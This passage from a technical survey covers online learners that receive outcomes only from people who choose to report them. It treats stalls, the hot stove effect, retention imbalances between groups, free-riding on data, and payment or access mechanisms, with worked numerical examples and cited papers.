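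A small group of people who always opt in is enough to prevent a stall. Suppose a share q of people opt in regardless of the error estimate, and their outcomes are like everyone else's. The opt-in rate never falls below q, so regret over T rounds is at most about (σ²/q) ln T, as with a constant opt-in rate of q. Regret is usually much lower in practice, because other people join as the error estimate falls. If one person in a hundred always reports, a learner with four outcomes waits 100 arrivals on average for the fifth, which adds 25 to its regret. After that it improves much as before, and its regret over a million rounds is about 43 instead of 250,000. Dean and colleagues give an example of such loyalty, in which a population always gives one service 20% of its participation and divides the rest according to quality.

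### The hot stove effect

The learner in the small model knows σ, so its error estimate can only fall. If it had to estimate σ from the outcomes it sees, it could stall through bad luck. With five outcomes from a normal distribution, there is a 29% chance that the estimated σ/√n is 0.5 or more, which is too high for anyone to opt in, even though the true figure is 0.447. The learner then never gets the outcomes that would correct its estimate. An estimate that is too low does get corrected, because people opt in and reveal their outcomes.

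This asymmetry is an example of the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March described in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. People who try an option again if it seems good and avoid it if it seems bad will correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. The greedy bank that rejects a whole group after a few unlucky loans makes the same mistake. Denrell also connects the effect to online reviews. If people don't buy products with poor reviews, nobody writes the new reviews that would show the old ones were unrepresentative.

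Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even if a bad impression reduces the number of further trials without ending them. In the main example, an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The average of all the payoffs has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time.

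The final average is biased because a bad start affects it more than an equally likely good start does. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more payoffs with an expected value of 0 bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the single extra payoff brings it only to −2/3.

Denrell proves that this happens for any payoff distribution, as long as a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. If a higher first average leads to a smaller second sample, the bias is positive. The bias also affects learners who give more weight to recent payoffs. Bayesian learners, who take the sample size into account, have no bias on average, but when the prior and the payoffs are normally distributed, more than half still end up with a belief below the prior mean. The others overestimate by more, which balances the average.

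Under selective feedback, this bias appears when the decision to opt in depends on the prediction. Suppose an app predicts recovery times for each hospital, and patients avoid hospitals with long predicted recoveries. A hospital that had a few slow recoveries early would get fewer patients, so its predicted recovery time would tend to stay too high. If opting in depends only on n, as in the small model with known σ, the average is unbiased. Denrell notes that the bias also disappears as the number of samples grows, so it does lasting harm mainly when an option gets few or no further trials.

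### When only satisfied people stay

When people's outcomes differ, the learner's measured error can also fall while its error on the whole population rises. Suppose half of the population has outcome 1 and half has outcome 0. The learner makes a single prediction, m, for everyone, and a group leaves if its absolute error is greater than 0.5. The best prediction is 0.5, with an average squared loss of 0.25. Suppose the first sample happens to contain more people with outcome 1, so that m = 0.6. The group with outcome 0 then has an error of 0.6 and leaves. If the learner retrains on the people who remain, it predicts 1, and its measured loss falls to 0 while its average squared loss on the whole population rises to 0.5.

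| Stage | Prediction | Squared loss among participants | Squared loss over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The group with outcome 0 leaves | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| The learner retrains on those who stayed | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The error on participants falls from 0.26 to zero, while the average loss over everyone almost doubles. No later data would reveal the problem, because everyone who still reports has outcome 1.

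With a tolerance of exactly 0.5, any imbalance in the first sample makes one group leave. If the learner starts with ten people chosen at random, the sample splits five and five only 25% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.55, both groups stay despite a small imbalance. This happens 73% of the time with a first sample of 100 people and more than 99% of the time with 1,000.

Hashimoto and colleagues analyse a gradual version of this process, the example with groups at −1 and +1 in which the probability of staying falls exponentially with a user's loss. Equal numbers of new users from each group also arrive in every round. Suppose that the +1 group's share of users is slightly more than half, at 1/2 + δ. The learner's prediction moves from 0 to 2δ, so the group's loss falls from 1 to about 1 − 4δ, and the other group's loss rises to about 1 + 4δ. Working through their equations, the next round's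 excess share is about

e^(−1) × (1 + 2) × δ ≈ 1.10 δ

The 1 in the bracket represents the existing excess, and the 2 represents the change in how many people leave. So the imbalance grows by about 10% each round and doubles in about seven rounds.

The balance can be stable if people leave more readily. If the probability of staying is e^(−k × loss), the growth factor is e^(−k)(1 + 2k), which falls below 1 when k is above about 1.26, meaning that fewer than about 28% of users stay when their loss is 1. Most users in any round are then newcomers, who restore the balance because they arrive in equal numbers from both groups. With absolute instead of squared loss, the best prediction is the median, which jumps to one group's value as soon as that group has a majority. Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention function can then make the balance stable.

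Other kinds of decision can drive people away in the same manner. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, study a decision-maker that accepts or rejects people from two groups. They assume that when a group's share rises, the decisions become better for that group and worse for the other. Starting from a nearly empty system, once a group's share begins to rise or fall, it continues in the same direction. If the two groups' retention rates settle at π_a and π_b, and b_a and b_b new people arrive in each round, the ratio of their sizes approaches

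(b_a / b_b) × (1 − π_b) / (1 − π_a)

With equal arrivals and retention rates of 90% and 50%, the first group ends up five times as large as the second.

Zhang and colleagues show that the imbalance can still grow if the decision-maker follows a common fairness rule, such as using the same cutoff for both groups, accepting the same share of each or giving them equal false positive rates. If people leave because of their loss, both groups leave at the same rate under a rule that gives them the same expected loss, so their sizes stay in proportion to arrivals. But people may leave for other reasons, for example because qualified members of their group are not accepted much more often than unqualified ones. A fairness rule therefore has to equalise whatever makes people leave, which the decision-maker may not know. Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on synthetic data and on a dataset of people's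 incomes, but they simulated the departures.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. Their learner minimises its loss on the worst plausible mixture of the people it sees. In effect, it ignores everyone whose loss is below a certain level and gives extra weight to people whose loss is far above it. In the two-group example, this would keep m near 0.5. In their simulation, ordinary training worked well for both groups at first, but in most runs the minority's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. With their method, it stayed at about 80%.

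They also asked 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to retype tweets in African-American or Standard-American English using an autocomplete system. Based on the answers, they estimated that robust training would raise the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%, with a small decline for the majority. These figures come from a survey question and a simulated population, so they do not show that more people would have stayed.

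Robust training can only give extra weight to people who are still in the data. The guarantee assumes that every group starts with a certain minimum share and makes up at least that share of newcomers. In the two-group example, a learner that has reached m = 1 and gets no newcomers from the other group would stay there. The method can also give extra weight to outliers or deliberately corrupted data as if they were a neglected minority.

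*Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* aims for participation to approach 100% in every group. This is a stronger goal than equal group shares, which could persist even as everybody leaves. In its model, users who leave after a wrong prediction return with a small probability. The method builds a simplified model of how people leave and return, then chooses a sequence of predictors that raises future participation, even if this means more errors now. In simulations it favoured the minority slightly, kept it engaged and did better than methods that minimise the current loss. The result depends on how closely the simplified model matches people's real behaviour.

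### Learners that compete for users

People who leave a poor service may find a better one. If a second learner entered the two-group example, one could predict 1 and the other 0, and nobody would have any loss. Dean and colleagues prove a similar but more general result, assuming that each group moves towards services with lower losses and that each service retrains to lower the loss on its current users. The total loss, summed over everyone at the services they use, then never rises. Apart from some fragile ties, every stable state assigns each group entirely to one service.

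This state can be far from the best one. Dean and colleagues compare the process to k-means clustering, a method that sorts data points into clusters around k centres and can get stuck in a poor arrangement. Splitting one service into two identical ones can get the process moving again, which lowers the total loss. In their simulation with 50 groups, however, some groups did worse as more services appeared. In another simulation, three services predicted commuting times for six racial groups in California census data, and the groups ended up divided among the services. The groups ranged in size from 1.2% to 61% of the population.

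A specialised platform may be good for its own users but poor for everyone else, which matters if it wants to attract new users or if some people use it out of habit. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures each platform's loss over the whole population, including people who never use it, as regret does here. In its model, each person has a favourite platform. With probability τ they use it whatever its quality, and otherwise they use the platform whose prediction is best for them. Each platform updates its model only when someone uses it.

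They prove that for any τ of at least one half, there are markets where a single model could serve everyone well but some platform ends up with an arbitrarily large loss over the population. In these markets, each platform eventually learns only from people who already prefer it, so it fits them perfectly but never learns to serve anyone else. They call this the overspecialization trap. Unlike in the stall, data keeps arriving, but all of it comes from the same kind of user. When τ is below one half, there may be several possible final states, and which one occurs depends on the platforms' initial models.

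As a remedy, Narang and colleagues propose that a platform probe its rivals. It collects questions or user profiles from the whole population, gets other platforms' predictions for them, and trains on the median prediction alongside its own users' outcomes. Developers of language models already do something similar. Alpaca, for example, was trained on text generated by an OpenAI model.

Probing helps only if the rivals' answers are accurate. It works if most platforms are good for the whole population, or if the platform knows of a good market leader or a subset of rivals that are mostly good. It also works if each rival is good only for its own users, as long as the platform knows which rival each person prefers and asks that one. The platform can then combine those rivals' answers into a model that works for everyone.

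Narang and colleagues tested this by predicting whether 38,221 people in Alabama census data had jobs. They simulated preferences by sorting people into five clusters, each with its own favourite platform. Probing raised one platform's accuracy over everyone from about 60% to 78%, which cut its gap to a model trained on all the data from about 18 percentage points to 1. In a test that varied the number of probes, about 50 were enough to reach that level. On the MovieLens dataset of film ratings, probing reduced the platform's squared loss from about 6.2 to 3.5. The method needs at least one other learner with useful knowledge, so it can't help a learner that is the first of its kind.

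### Getting past the threshold

The most direct way to end a stall is to get outcomes from somewhere else, such as an earlier study. In the small model, this seed data only has to bring n above σ²/c_max², though it is sensible to collect a little extra because the learner doesn't know c_max. The seed outcomes must also come from the same population as later ones. If different groups have different outcomes, the learner needs enough data on each group. In the two-group example with a tolerance of exactly 0.5, even a large random sample would rarely be balanced enough.

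The learner could also end a stall by publishing an error estimate that is too low. If it claimed an error of 0.4 with four outcomes, 20% of people would opt in. The first of them would get a less accurate prediction than they had agreed to. The model doesn't cover what happens when they notice.

Payment can replace the missing incentive. It may only need to be temporary, because in the small model people start to opt in by themselves once the learner passes the threshold. An app with σ = 10 days and a c_max of 2 days needs 26 reports to pass it. If 36% of patients accepted an offer of payment, the app would have to make about 72 offers.

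That figure comes from one of two real clinical trials in which researchers tested the effect of paying participants. *Randomized evaluation of trial acceptability by incentive (RETAIN)* (2019), the study's protocol, lists two common ethical concerns, that payment might make people overlook the risks and that it might attract mainly the poor. One trial, with 654 people, tested a way to help people with depression stop smoking. The other, with 642 people, tested a walking programme for hospital patients. According to Physician's Weekly, 22% of people agreed to join the smoking trial without payment, compared with 36% at the next payment level. According to the summary in Links Medicus' *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation* (2021), payment raised enrolment in only one of the two trials, and neither showed signs of the two ethical problems. A learner therefore can't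 assume that payment will bring in more people.

Instead of paying people, a learner can try to guarantee that participants are no worse off than if they had stayed away. *Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials* (Li and Slivkins, 2022) shows how a trial can do this on average. Researchers want to assign treatments at random, but each patient prefers the treatment that seems best. The later version, *Exploration and Incentivizing Participation in Randomized Trials*, also considers experiments on online platforms, where users may dislike being assigned at random.

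Suppose patients believe that an old drug works for 50% of people, and that a new drug is equally likely to work for 70% or 20%. The new drug's expected success rate is 45%, so a patient who can get either drug would choose the old one. A trial that assigned the drugs by a coin flip would have an expected success rate of 47.5%, which is still below 50%, so patients would decline to join.

Li and Slivkins' design begins with a short warm-up stage that tests both drugs. In the main stage, each patient gets a random drug with probability ε and otherwise the drug that did better in the warm-up. If the warm-up always identified the better drug, a patient who received it would have an expected success rate of 60%, because half the time the new drug would turn out to be better. With random assignment mixed in, the expected rate is

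60% − 12.5% × ε

This is at least 50% if ε is at most 0.8. The design uses half of that maximum, ε = 0.4, to allow for mistakes in the warm-up. Joining then gives patients an expected success rate of about 55%, which is better than staying out. Each drug still goes to at least 20% of patients, so the trial can estimate how well both work.

The estimate is less precise than it would be if a coin flip decided which drug each patient gets. With 1,000 patients in the main stage, the typical error in a drug's estimated success rate is at most about 7 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the coin flip. Li and Slivkins prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T for T patients, and that no design whose main stage doesn't adapt to new data can do better by more than a constant factor. The estimate remains valid even if the types of patient who join change over time.

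Several conditions have to hold:

- Patients must believe that the trial could find a treatment better than the one they would choose themselves.
- They must not see the trial's data. If they learned that the new drug had worked for only 20% in the warm-up, joining would offer a success rate of 44%, and they would take the old drug outside the trial.
- The trial must commit to its design in advance and explain it to them.
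- The designers must know what patients believe. The basic model assumes that all patients have the same beliefs.
- The warm-up must produce enough data, either by paying volunteers or by another method that makes participation worthwhile.

Li and Slivkins argue that hiding interim data and fixing the design in advance are already normal in clinical trials. The amount of warm-up data is harder to judge. In this example, their formula requires about 16,000 observations of each drug, but about 20 of each would be enough to keep joining worthwhile, since the difference between 55% and 50% is large enough to allow for an occasional wrong choice. The formula's figure is so high because it has to hold for any set of beliefs. When patients differ in what they want, the most reluctant type limits how much the trial can randomise. If that type is rare, the designers can accept a less precise estimate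 for it in exchange for more randomisation among everyone else.

The design works because only participants get a treatment chosen with the help of hidden data. In the selective feedback protocol, everyone sees the prediction before deciding whether to opt in. A learner could create a similar incentive by showing its predictions only to people who agree to report their outcomes, but it would still need enough data to make those predictions worth having.

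A platform can also influence what people try by choosing which past results to show them. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) studies people who choose between options after reading earlier ratings. If everyone sees every rating, people can all settle on a worse option. Suppose option A satisfies 50% of people, option B satisfies 60%, and each has one rating so far. There is a 20% chance that A's rating is good and B's is bad. Everyone then chooses A, because its average stays above zero while B's stays at zero.

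Their solution is to divide early users into focus groups, whose members see only their own group's ratings. With ten groups, the chance that all ten start with this misleading pair of ratings is about one in ten million. Later users see the data from all the groups. The platform decides in advance whose ratings each person will see, so it can't select them to make an option look good, and users can take them at face value.

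With only these two levels, the platform learns slowly because the groups keep trying bad options for too long. Its regret grows at the same T^(2/3) rate as that of the bank that accepts everyone at first. Adding intermediate levels, where some users see the ratings of a few groups and try an option again only if the results are close, reduces regret to the √T rate of ordinary bandits. The platform has to keep the groups mostly separate, although a little information passing between them does little harm. Users also have to choose an option and rate it, so the method doesn't work if they would rather choose none.

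## When people stop contributing once the learner is good enough

Someone who reveals outcomes to get better predictions has less reason to do so as the learner improves. For example, a patient with a chronic illness might have the same treatment every few months and check the app's predicted recovery time each time. Reporting the outcome takes effort and gives up some privacy, but it improves the patient's next prediction. One of the first reports the app receives improves that prediction noticeably, while the ten-thousandth makes almost no difference. The opt-in rate therefore falls as the error estimate shrinks, whereas it rises if people seek out a learner that is already accurate.

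### What one more outcome is worth

In the small model, the expected excess loss with n outcomes is σ²/n. One more outcome lowers the excess loss of a later prediction by

σ²/n − σ²/(n + 1) = σ² / (n(n + 1))

Someone who will use one later prediction reveals their outcome if this gain is at least c, the burden of revealing, measured in the same units as the loss. Someone who will come back k times gains about k times as much, if nobody else reveals in the meantime. These calculations belong to the small model and are not published theorems. The argument assumes repeated use. Someone who has only one hernia operation gains nothing from better predictions afterwards, so they would need another reason to report, such as wanting to help others.

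Let σ = 1 and let the burden of revealing an outcome be c = 0.0001 for everyone. The 100th outcome lowers the excess loss by 1/9,900, which is just above c, but the 101st would lower it by 1/10,100, which is just below. Contributions therefore stop at n = 100, and the excess loss stays at 0.01 per round. Regret over a million rounds is about 10,000, compared with about 14 if everyone revealed.

In general, contributions stop at about n = σ/√c and the excess loss stays near σ√c, so regret is linear. By the counting argument, it would be linear however the learner used the 100 outcomes. Making it easier to report lowers c, but regret falls only in proportion to √c. If c fell to a hundredth of its value, contributions would stop at 1,000 instead of 100, and regret over a million rounds would still be about 1,000.

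The learner stops improving because each person ignores how much revealing their outcome would help everyone else. Revealing the 101st outcome would cost one person 0.0001 but lower the loss on each of almost a million later predictions by 1/10,100, or about 99 in total. Regret doesn't include the cost of revealing, so the table adds the two together.

| Who reveals | Regret over a million rounds | Total cost of revealing | Sum |
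|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14.4 | 100 | 114 |
| The first 95,000 people | 21.6 | 9.5 | 31 |
| People who gain from it themselves (the first 100) | 10,004 | 0.01 | 10,004 |

The plan in the second row comes close to the lowest possible total loss. Collecting later outcomes would add more loss than it prevents, but people acting in their own interest stop contributing far too early.

### When costs differ

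If some people can reveal very cheaply, contributions slow down but never stop. Suppose that σ = 1 and that costs range evenly from 0 to 1. The probability that the next person's cost is low enough is then 1/(n(n + 1)), so the learner waits 110 arrivals on average for its next outcome when it has 10, and 10,100 arrivals when it has 100. Treating n as a continuous quantity that grows at a rate of about 1/n² per round gives

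n ≈ (3t)^(1/3)

after t rounds. While the learner holds n outcomes, it loses 1/n in each of about n(n + 1) rounds, which adds n + 1 to its regret. Adding up over all values of n gives a total of about n²/2, so

regret ≈ ½ (3T)^(2/3)

After a million rounds with varying costs, the learner has about 144 outcomes and a regret of about 10,400, slightly more than in the equal-cost example. In longer runs, regret is lower with varying costs. Over 100 million rounds, it is about 224,000 with varying costs and a million with equal costs.

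The growth rate depends on how many people have costs close to zero. If the share of people with a cost below x is x^a, the opt-in rate is about n^(−2a) and n grows like t^(1/(2a+1)). Regret then grows like T^(2a/(2a+1)).

| a | Share with a cost below 0.01 | Average cost | Outcomes after a million rounds | Growth of regret | Regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10% | 0.33 | 1,414 | T^(1/2) | 1,400 |
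| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 144 | T^(2/3) | 10,400 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.67 | 22 | T^(4/5) | 57,000 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the average cost doubles but regret rises about fortyfold. So a designer would do better to find a few people who don't mind reporting at all than to make reporting a little easier for everyone. As with the stall, a fixed share of people who always reveal is enough to keep regret logarithmic. If everyone's cost is at least some positive amount, contributions stop, as in the equal-cost example.

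### Accuracy as a public good

*Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game* (Ioannidis and Loiseau, 2013) treats the accuracy of a statistical model as a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they contributed to it. Each person in the game has public features, such as age, and a private number, such as a test result, which they report after adding as much random noise as they like. More noise protects their privacy but makes the shared model less accurate, and infinite noise amounts to opting out. Each person minimises the sum of two terms, one for lost privacy and one for the model's error, and the error term is the same for everyone.

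Ioannidis and Loiseau look for a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. They prove that there is exactly one in which everyone's cost is finite, but there are also equilibria with infinite costs. If nobody else reports, one person's data cannot determine a model with several features, so that person has no reason to report either. This resembles the stall, except that it comes from people waiting for each other.

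Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects*, apply the model to estimating a mean. They measure each report by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, and find that everyone's precision shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Suppose σ = 1 and the privacy cost is the square of the precision. Their formula then gives the estimate a variance of about 0.126 with 1,000 people and 0.0126 with a million, compared with 0.001 and 0.000001 if everyone reported their exact number.

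Roussillon, Gast and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates with Strategic Data Sources*, extend this to regression when people don't know each other's features. If a precision of ℓ costs ℓ^p, the mean squared error of the estimated model shrinks like

n^(−(p−1)/(p+1))

where n is the number of people. With p = 2, halving the error takes eight times as many people instead of twice as many. With p = 1 the error does not shrink at all, because the extra people only replace what others would have contributed. Linear costs are plausible when more precision means taking more measurements. The equal-cost example behaves in the same way, since its 100 outcomes do not depend on how many people arrive.

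Roussillon and colleagues show that the slowdown occurs both with generalized least squares, which gives more weight to more precise reports, and with ordinary least squares, which weights all reports equally. Ordinary least squares is also more fragile, since one person who finds precise reporting very burdensome can make the estimate arbitrarily bad. They conclude that a researcher who needs a certain accuracy should plan for more participants than the standard formulas suggest.

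An analyst can improve accuracy without paying anyone. Chessa and colleagues propose a minimum precision, where people either report at least that precisely or stay out. In the example with 1,000 people, each would choose a precision of about 0.008. If the analyst sets the minimum at 0.010, each person still does slightly better by taking part, and the variance falls from 0.126 to 0.100. A higher minimum would make some people leave. In their simulations, the best minimum improved accuracy by at most 20% to 40%. The health app in effect already sets a minimum precision, because patients can only report their recovery time exactly or not at all. Letting them give a rough range might bring in more reports, but it could also lead people who now report exactly to give a range instead.

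### Making access depend on contributing

An organisation can reduce free-riding by sharing data only with those who contribute. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* analyses this for parties that collect data on the same mean at a cost of c per data point. Each party's total cost is its squared error plus its collection costs. If all data go into a common pool, parties stop collecting when the pool holds σ/√c points, the same stopping point as in the small model. The table applies the paper's formulas to 100 parties with σ = 1 and c = 0.0001.

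| Arrangement | Points collected | Sum of all parties' totals |
|---|---|---|
| Each party works alone | 10,000 | 2.00 |
| Common pool | 100 | 1.01 |
| The paper's mechanism | 1,000 | at most 0.40 |
| Best possible cooperation | 1,000 | 0.20 |

Under the best plan, each party collects ten points. But if the others do so, a party can cut its own total from 0.0020 to 0.0010 by collecting nothing. Giving the pooled data only to parties that submit at least ten points solves this if nobody can invent data. Otherwise, a party might submit ten made-up numbers, take everyone else's data and ignore its own submission. A simple plausibility check would not prevent this, because a party could collect two or three real points and generate the rest from them.

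The paper's mechanism penalizes inaccurate submissions instead of small ones. It compares the average of a party's submission with the average of a random sample of the others' data. The party gets that sample unchanged and the rest of the data with added noise, which increases with the gap between the two averages. A party that collected too little or invented its data tends to have a larger gap, so it gets worse data. If all the others collect their ten points and report them honestly, a party can do no better than to do the same. The sum of all parties' totals is then at most twice the best possible. If parties have to use the mechanism's estimate and never see the data, the sum can be arbitrarily close to the best possible.

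Such checks would work poorly in the health app. Each patient has a single outcome, and an honest report typically differs from the average by σ, or 10 days, so comparing a report with others gives little evidence of whether it is genuine.

Conditional access would still change people's incentives. Suppose a patient gets the next prediction only after reporting their last recovery. In the small model with σ = 1, if their outside option is off by 0.3, its excess loss is 0.09. After 100 outcomes the learner's excess loss is 0.01, so access to its predictions is worth 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, or 800 times the 0.0001 cost of reporting. This value rises as the learner improves, while the gain from improving the shared estimate falls. But a patient who has no further use for the predictions would have no reason to report.

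*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) considers more gradual conditions. A contract specifies how many of one party's samples another can use, depending on how many each has collected. For example, two parties could swap samples one for one. Once the data exist, copying them costs nothing, so sharing all of them with everyone would be best. The limits are useful only because they give parties a reason to collect data.

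Unequal data-collection costs make cooperation harder to sustain. Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, give an example with three parties, σ = 10 and costs of 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per point. The plan that minimizes the group's combined estimation error and collection cost has the first party collect all the data, about 95 points. That party's own error plus cost is then about 4.2, compared with 3.6 if it worked alone, so it would refuse to take part.

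Clinton and colleagues design a mechanism that leaves no party worse off than working alone. It has to make parties with higher costs collect some of the data, partly because it needs data from several parties to check each submission. In the worst case, the sum of the parties' totals is larger than the lowest possible under the same condition by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of parties. They prove that no mechanism can avoid this worst case in equilibrium.

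Parties may also need different data. In Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Alice and Bob each want a model that handles two kinds of case. Alice's data are mostly of one kind and Bob's mostly of the other. If each party's rare kind makes up 2% of its data, one sample from each covers both kinds 96% of the time. But if Bob contributes nothing, Alice will keep collecting until she finds the rare kind she needs, which takes about 50 samples on average. Bob then has no reason to contribute, so this is an equilibrium. In other examples even the best equilibrium requires far more samples than cooperation, and the ratio has no upper limit.

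Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is a central planner who decides how much each party should contribute and reimburses its costs. Parties then have no reason to lie about what their data look like. Finding the cheapest plan is computationally intractable in general, but the planner can efficiently find one whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

### Paying for outcomes

Unlike payments to end a stall, which can be temporary, payments to prevent free-riding have to continue while the learner improves, because people's own reason to contribute keeps shrinking. In the equal-cost example, the learner could reduce regret from about 10,000 to 22 by paying 0.0001 to each of the first 95,000 people, a total of 9.5. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a learner could offer everyone 0.02. About 2% would accept, for total payments of about 400, and regret over a million rounds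 would fall from about 10,400 to about 520.

*Low-Cost Learning via Active Data Procurement* (Abernethy, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studies a learner with a fixed budget. The learner offers each person a price for their data, and they accept if the price covers their private cost. Costs can depend on the data in any way. For instance, patients with a disease might want more money for their records than healthy people, so a learner that bought only cheap data would get an unrepresentative sample.

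Their learner therefore draws its prices at random, so it has some chance of buying any data point. It is half as likely to buy a point that costs four times as much, and more likely to buy one that would change the model more. As in the algorithm for feedback graphs, the learner divides each loss it sees by the probability of seeing it. The prices depend on data the learner hasn't seen yet, so a trusted third party such as a hospital could apply the pricing rule.

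Regret over T rounds is at most of order T/√B when the learner has a budget of B and each data point costs at most 1. Abernethy and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed predictor on all the data, including the data the learner did not buy, and they do not count the money spent. The bound is of order 10,000 for a million rounds and a budget of 10,000. If every data point costs 1, that budget buys about 10,000 points, and the bound matches the one for label-efficient prediction with 10,000 requests. The bound is lower when the expensive data are not the most useful.

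Regret can also include payments. In *Online Linear Regression with Paid Stochastic Features* (2026), by Merlis, Jang and Cesa-Bianchi, a learner pays to see a person's features more clearly before predicting their outcome, for example by compensating them for a loss of privacy. The learner's loss is the squared prediction error plus a multiple of the payment, and its regret is measured against the best fixed combination of a payment and a linear predictor. A learner with low regret may therefore make inaccurate predictions if the payments needed for better ones would cost more than the reduction in error is worth.

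If the learner knows how much each payment reduces the noise, it can use data from one payment level to work out how well any other would do, and regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. If it doesn't know this, it has to try different levels, and regret grows like T^(2/3). Merlis and colleagues prove that both rates are the best possible, again apart from logarithmic factors. However, their learner sees every outcome after its prediction, so these bounds account for paying for better inputs but not for the risk that people reveal nothing.

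Where people have a right to delete their data, the learner may have to pay to keep outcomes. *The Price of Ignorance* studies a mobile network operator that trains a language model on customers' data. Deletions make the model less accurate and force the operator to retrain it. The operator offers customers a price for leaving their data in the model and raises the price step by step until it has kept as much data as it wants. Each customer decides how much data to leave in at each price. In an extension, customers also care about the model's accuracy, which depends on how much everyone deletes, so leaving data in becomes a contribution to a public good.

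This method doesn't require the operator to know how much anyone values privacy or accuracy. In 5,000 simulated runs, *The Price of Ignorance* found that it achieved at least 99% of the total welfare of personalised prices, which would require that knowledge.

Free-riding gets worse in the small model when people can delete their outcomes. If leaving an outcome on record costs a person 0.0001 for each later prediction they use, people would delete outcomes until about 100 remained, even if the learner had already paid for 95,000. A single payment would therefore not be enough to keep the outcomes on record.

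Some people will not sell their personal information at any price a learner is likely to offer. Chessa and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 25% of people would accept money for it, although many companies successfully offer discounts or free services in exchange.

### The temptation to misstate the error

Everything so far assumes that the published error estimate is correct, but the learner can often get more outcomes by publishing a wrong one. Understating its error helps if accuracy attracts people, while overstating it helps if people contribute because the learner needs more data. This argument, too, is an analysis of the small model.

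A learner that understates its error can collect enough outcomes to bring its true error down to the published figure. The stalled learner with four outcomes could get 20% of people to opt in by publishing an error of 0.4 instead of its true error of 0.5. After about 15 arrivals it would have seven outcomes, and its true error would be 0.38. It would have misled the people who arrived in the meantime, but from then on it could publish the correct figure.

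If the learner overstates its error to keep people contributing, the overstatement grows as it collects more outcomes. In the equal-cost example, the learner could keep publishing an error slightly above 0.1, as if it still had 99 outcomes. Everyone would keep revealing, and regret over a million rounds would be about 14. By the end, the true error would be 0.001, about a hundredth of the published one, and the cost to a person of revealing an outcome would be about 100 million times the benefit to them.

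People would still be better off as a group than if contributions had stopped at 100, since the sum of regret and the cost of revealing would be 114 instead of 10,004. This is a weak justification for the lie, because payments or conditional access could achieve much the same openly. The false figure could also drive people away. Someone whose outside option has an error of 0.05 would choose it over a learner with a reported error of 0.1, even if the learner's true error is 0.001.

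The same person may have both motives, wanting a reasonably accurate learner but seeing no point in helping one that is already very good. If tolerances range evenly from 0 to 0.5 and the cost of revealing is 0.0001, publishing an error just above 0.1 would lead about 80% of people to reveal their outcomes, whatever the true error is. The learner would do best to publish that figure in every round, so people would learn nothing from it about the true error.

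Individuals can't easily tell from their own experience how accurate the learner is. The average squared gap between predictions and outcomes is σ² + e², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes and e is the learner's error. If σ² = 1, the average is 1.01 when e = 0.1 and 1.0001 when e = 0.01. It would take about 20,000 outcomes for that difference to be as large as its own standard error, so people could notice it only by pooling their results.

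An auditor who can count the outcomes could check the figure, because the error in the small model depends only on n and σ. With reliable audits, the learner would have to publish the true figure. It would then stall at four outcomes in the previous section's example, or stop at 100 in the equal-cost example, unless it found seed data, paid people or made access conditional.

If people suspect a lie but can't check, they have reason to ignore the published figure and act on what they expect from a typical learner. This hurts learners whose true figures would attract people. An audit would help an accurate learner when accuracy attracts people, and a learner with few outcomes when need attracts them. In either case, if a learner refuses an audit, people can infer that the true figure would have discouraged them.

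## When the decision to reveal depends on the outcome itself

If people's outcomes affect whether they reveal them, the revealed outcomes are a biased sample. A learner can then still be wrong no matter how much data it collects, unlike when people decide whether to reveal based only on the learner's accuracy.

### More data, same error

Suppose the app predicts whether patients will be back at work within a month, and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of all outcomes are 1. Patients reveal a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. (As before, calculations without a named source are illustrations, not published theorems.) Out of 1,000 patients, about 400 reveal a 1 and 100 reveal a 0, so the revealed average is 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the app predicts the revealed average, its squared error relative to the true average stays at 0.3² = 0.09 per round however long it runs, and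 regret over a million rounds is about 90,000.

The published error estimate does not account for the bias. After a million rounds the app has 500,000 outcomes, and σ is 0.5, so it estimates its error at 0.0007. The true error is more than 400 times as large. An app that picked three patients at random and got an answer from all of them would do better, because the average of three outcomes has an expected excess loss of 0.25/3, or about 0.083. If people opt in because the published error is small, the biased app would also keep gaining users.

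### Weighting by the chance of being revealed

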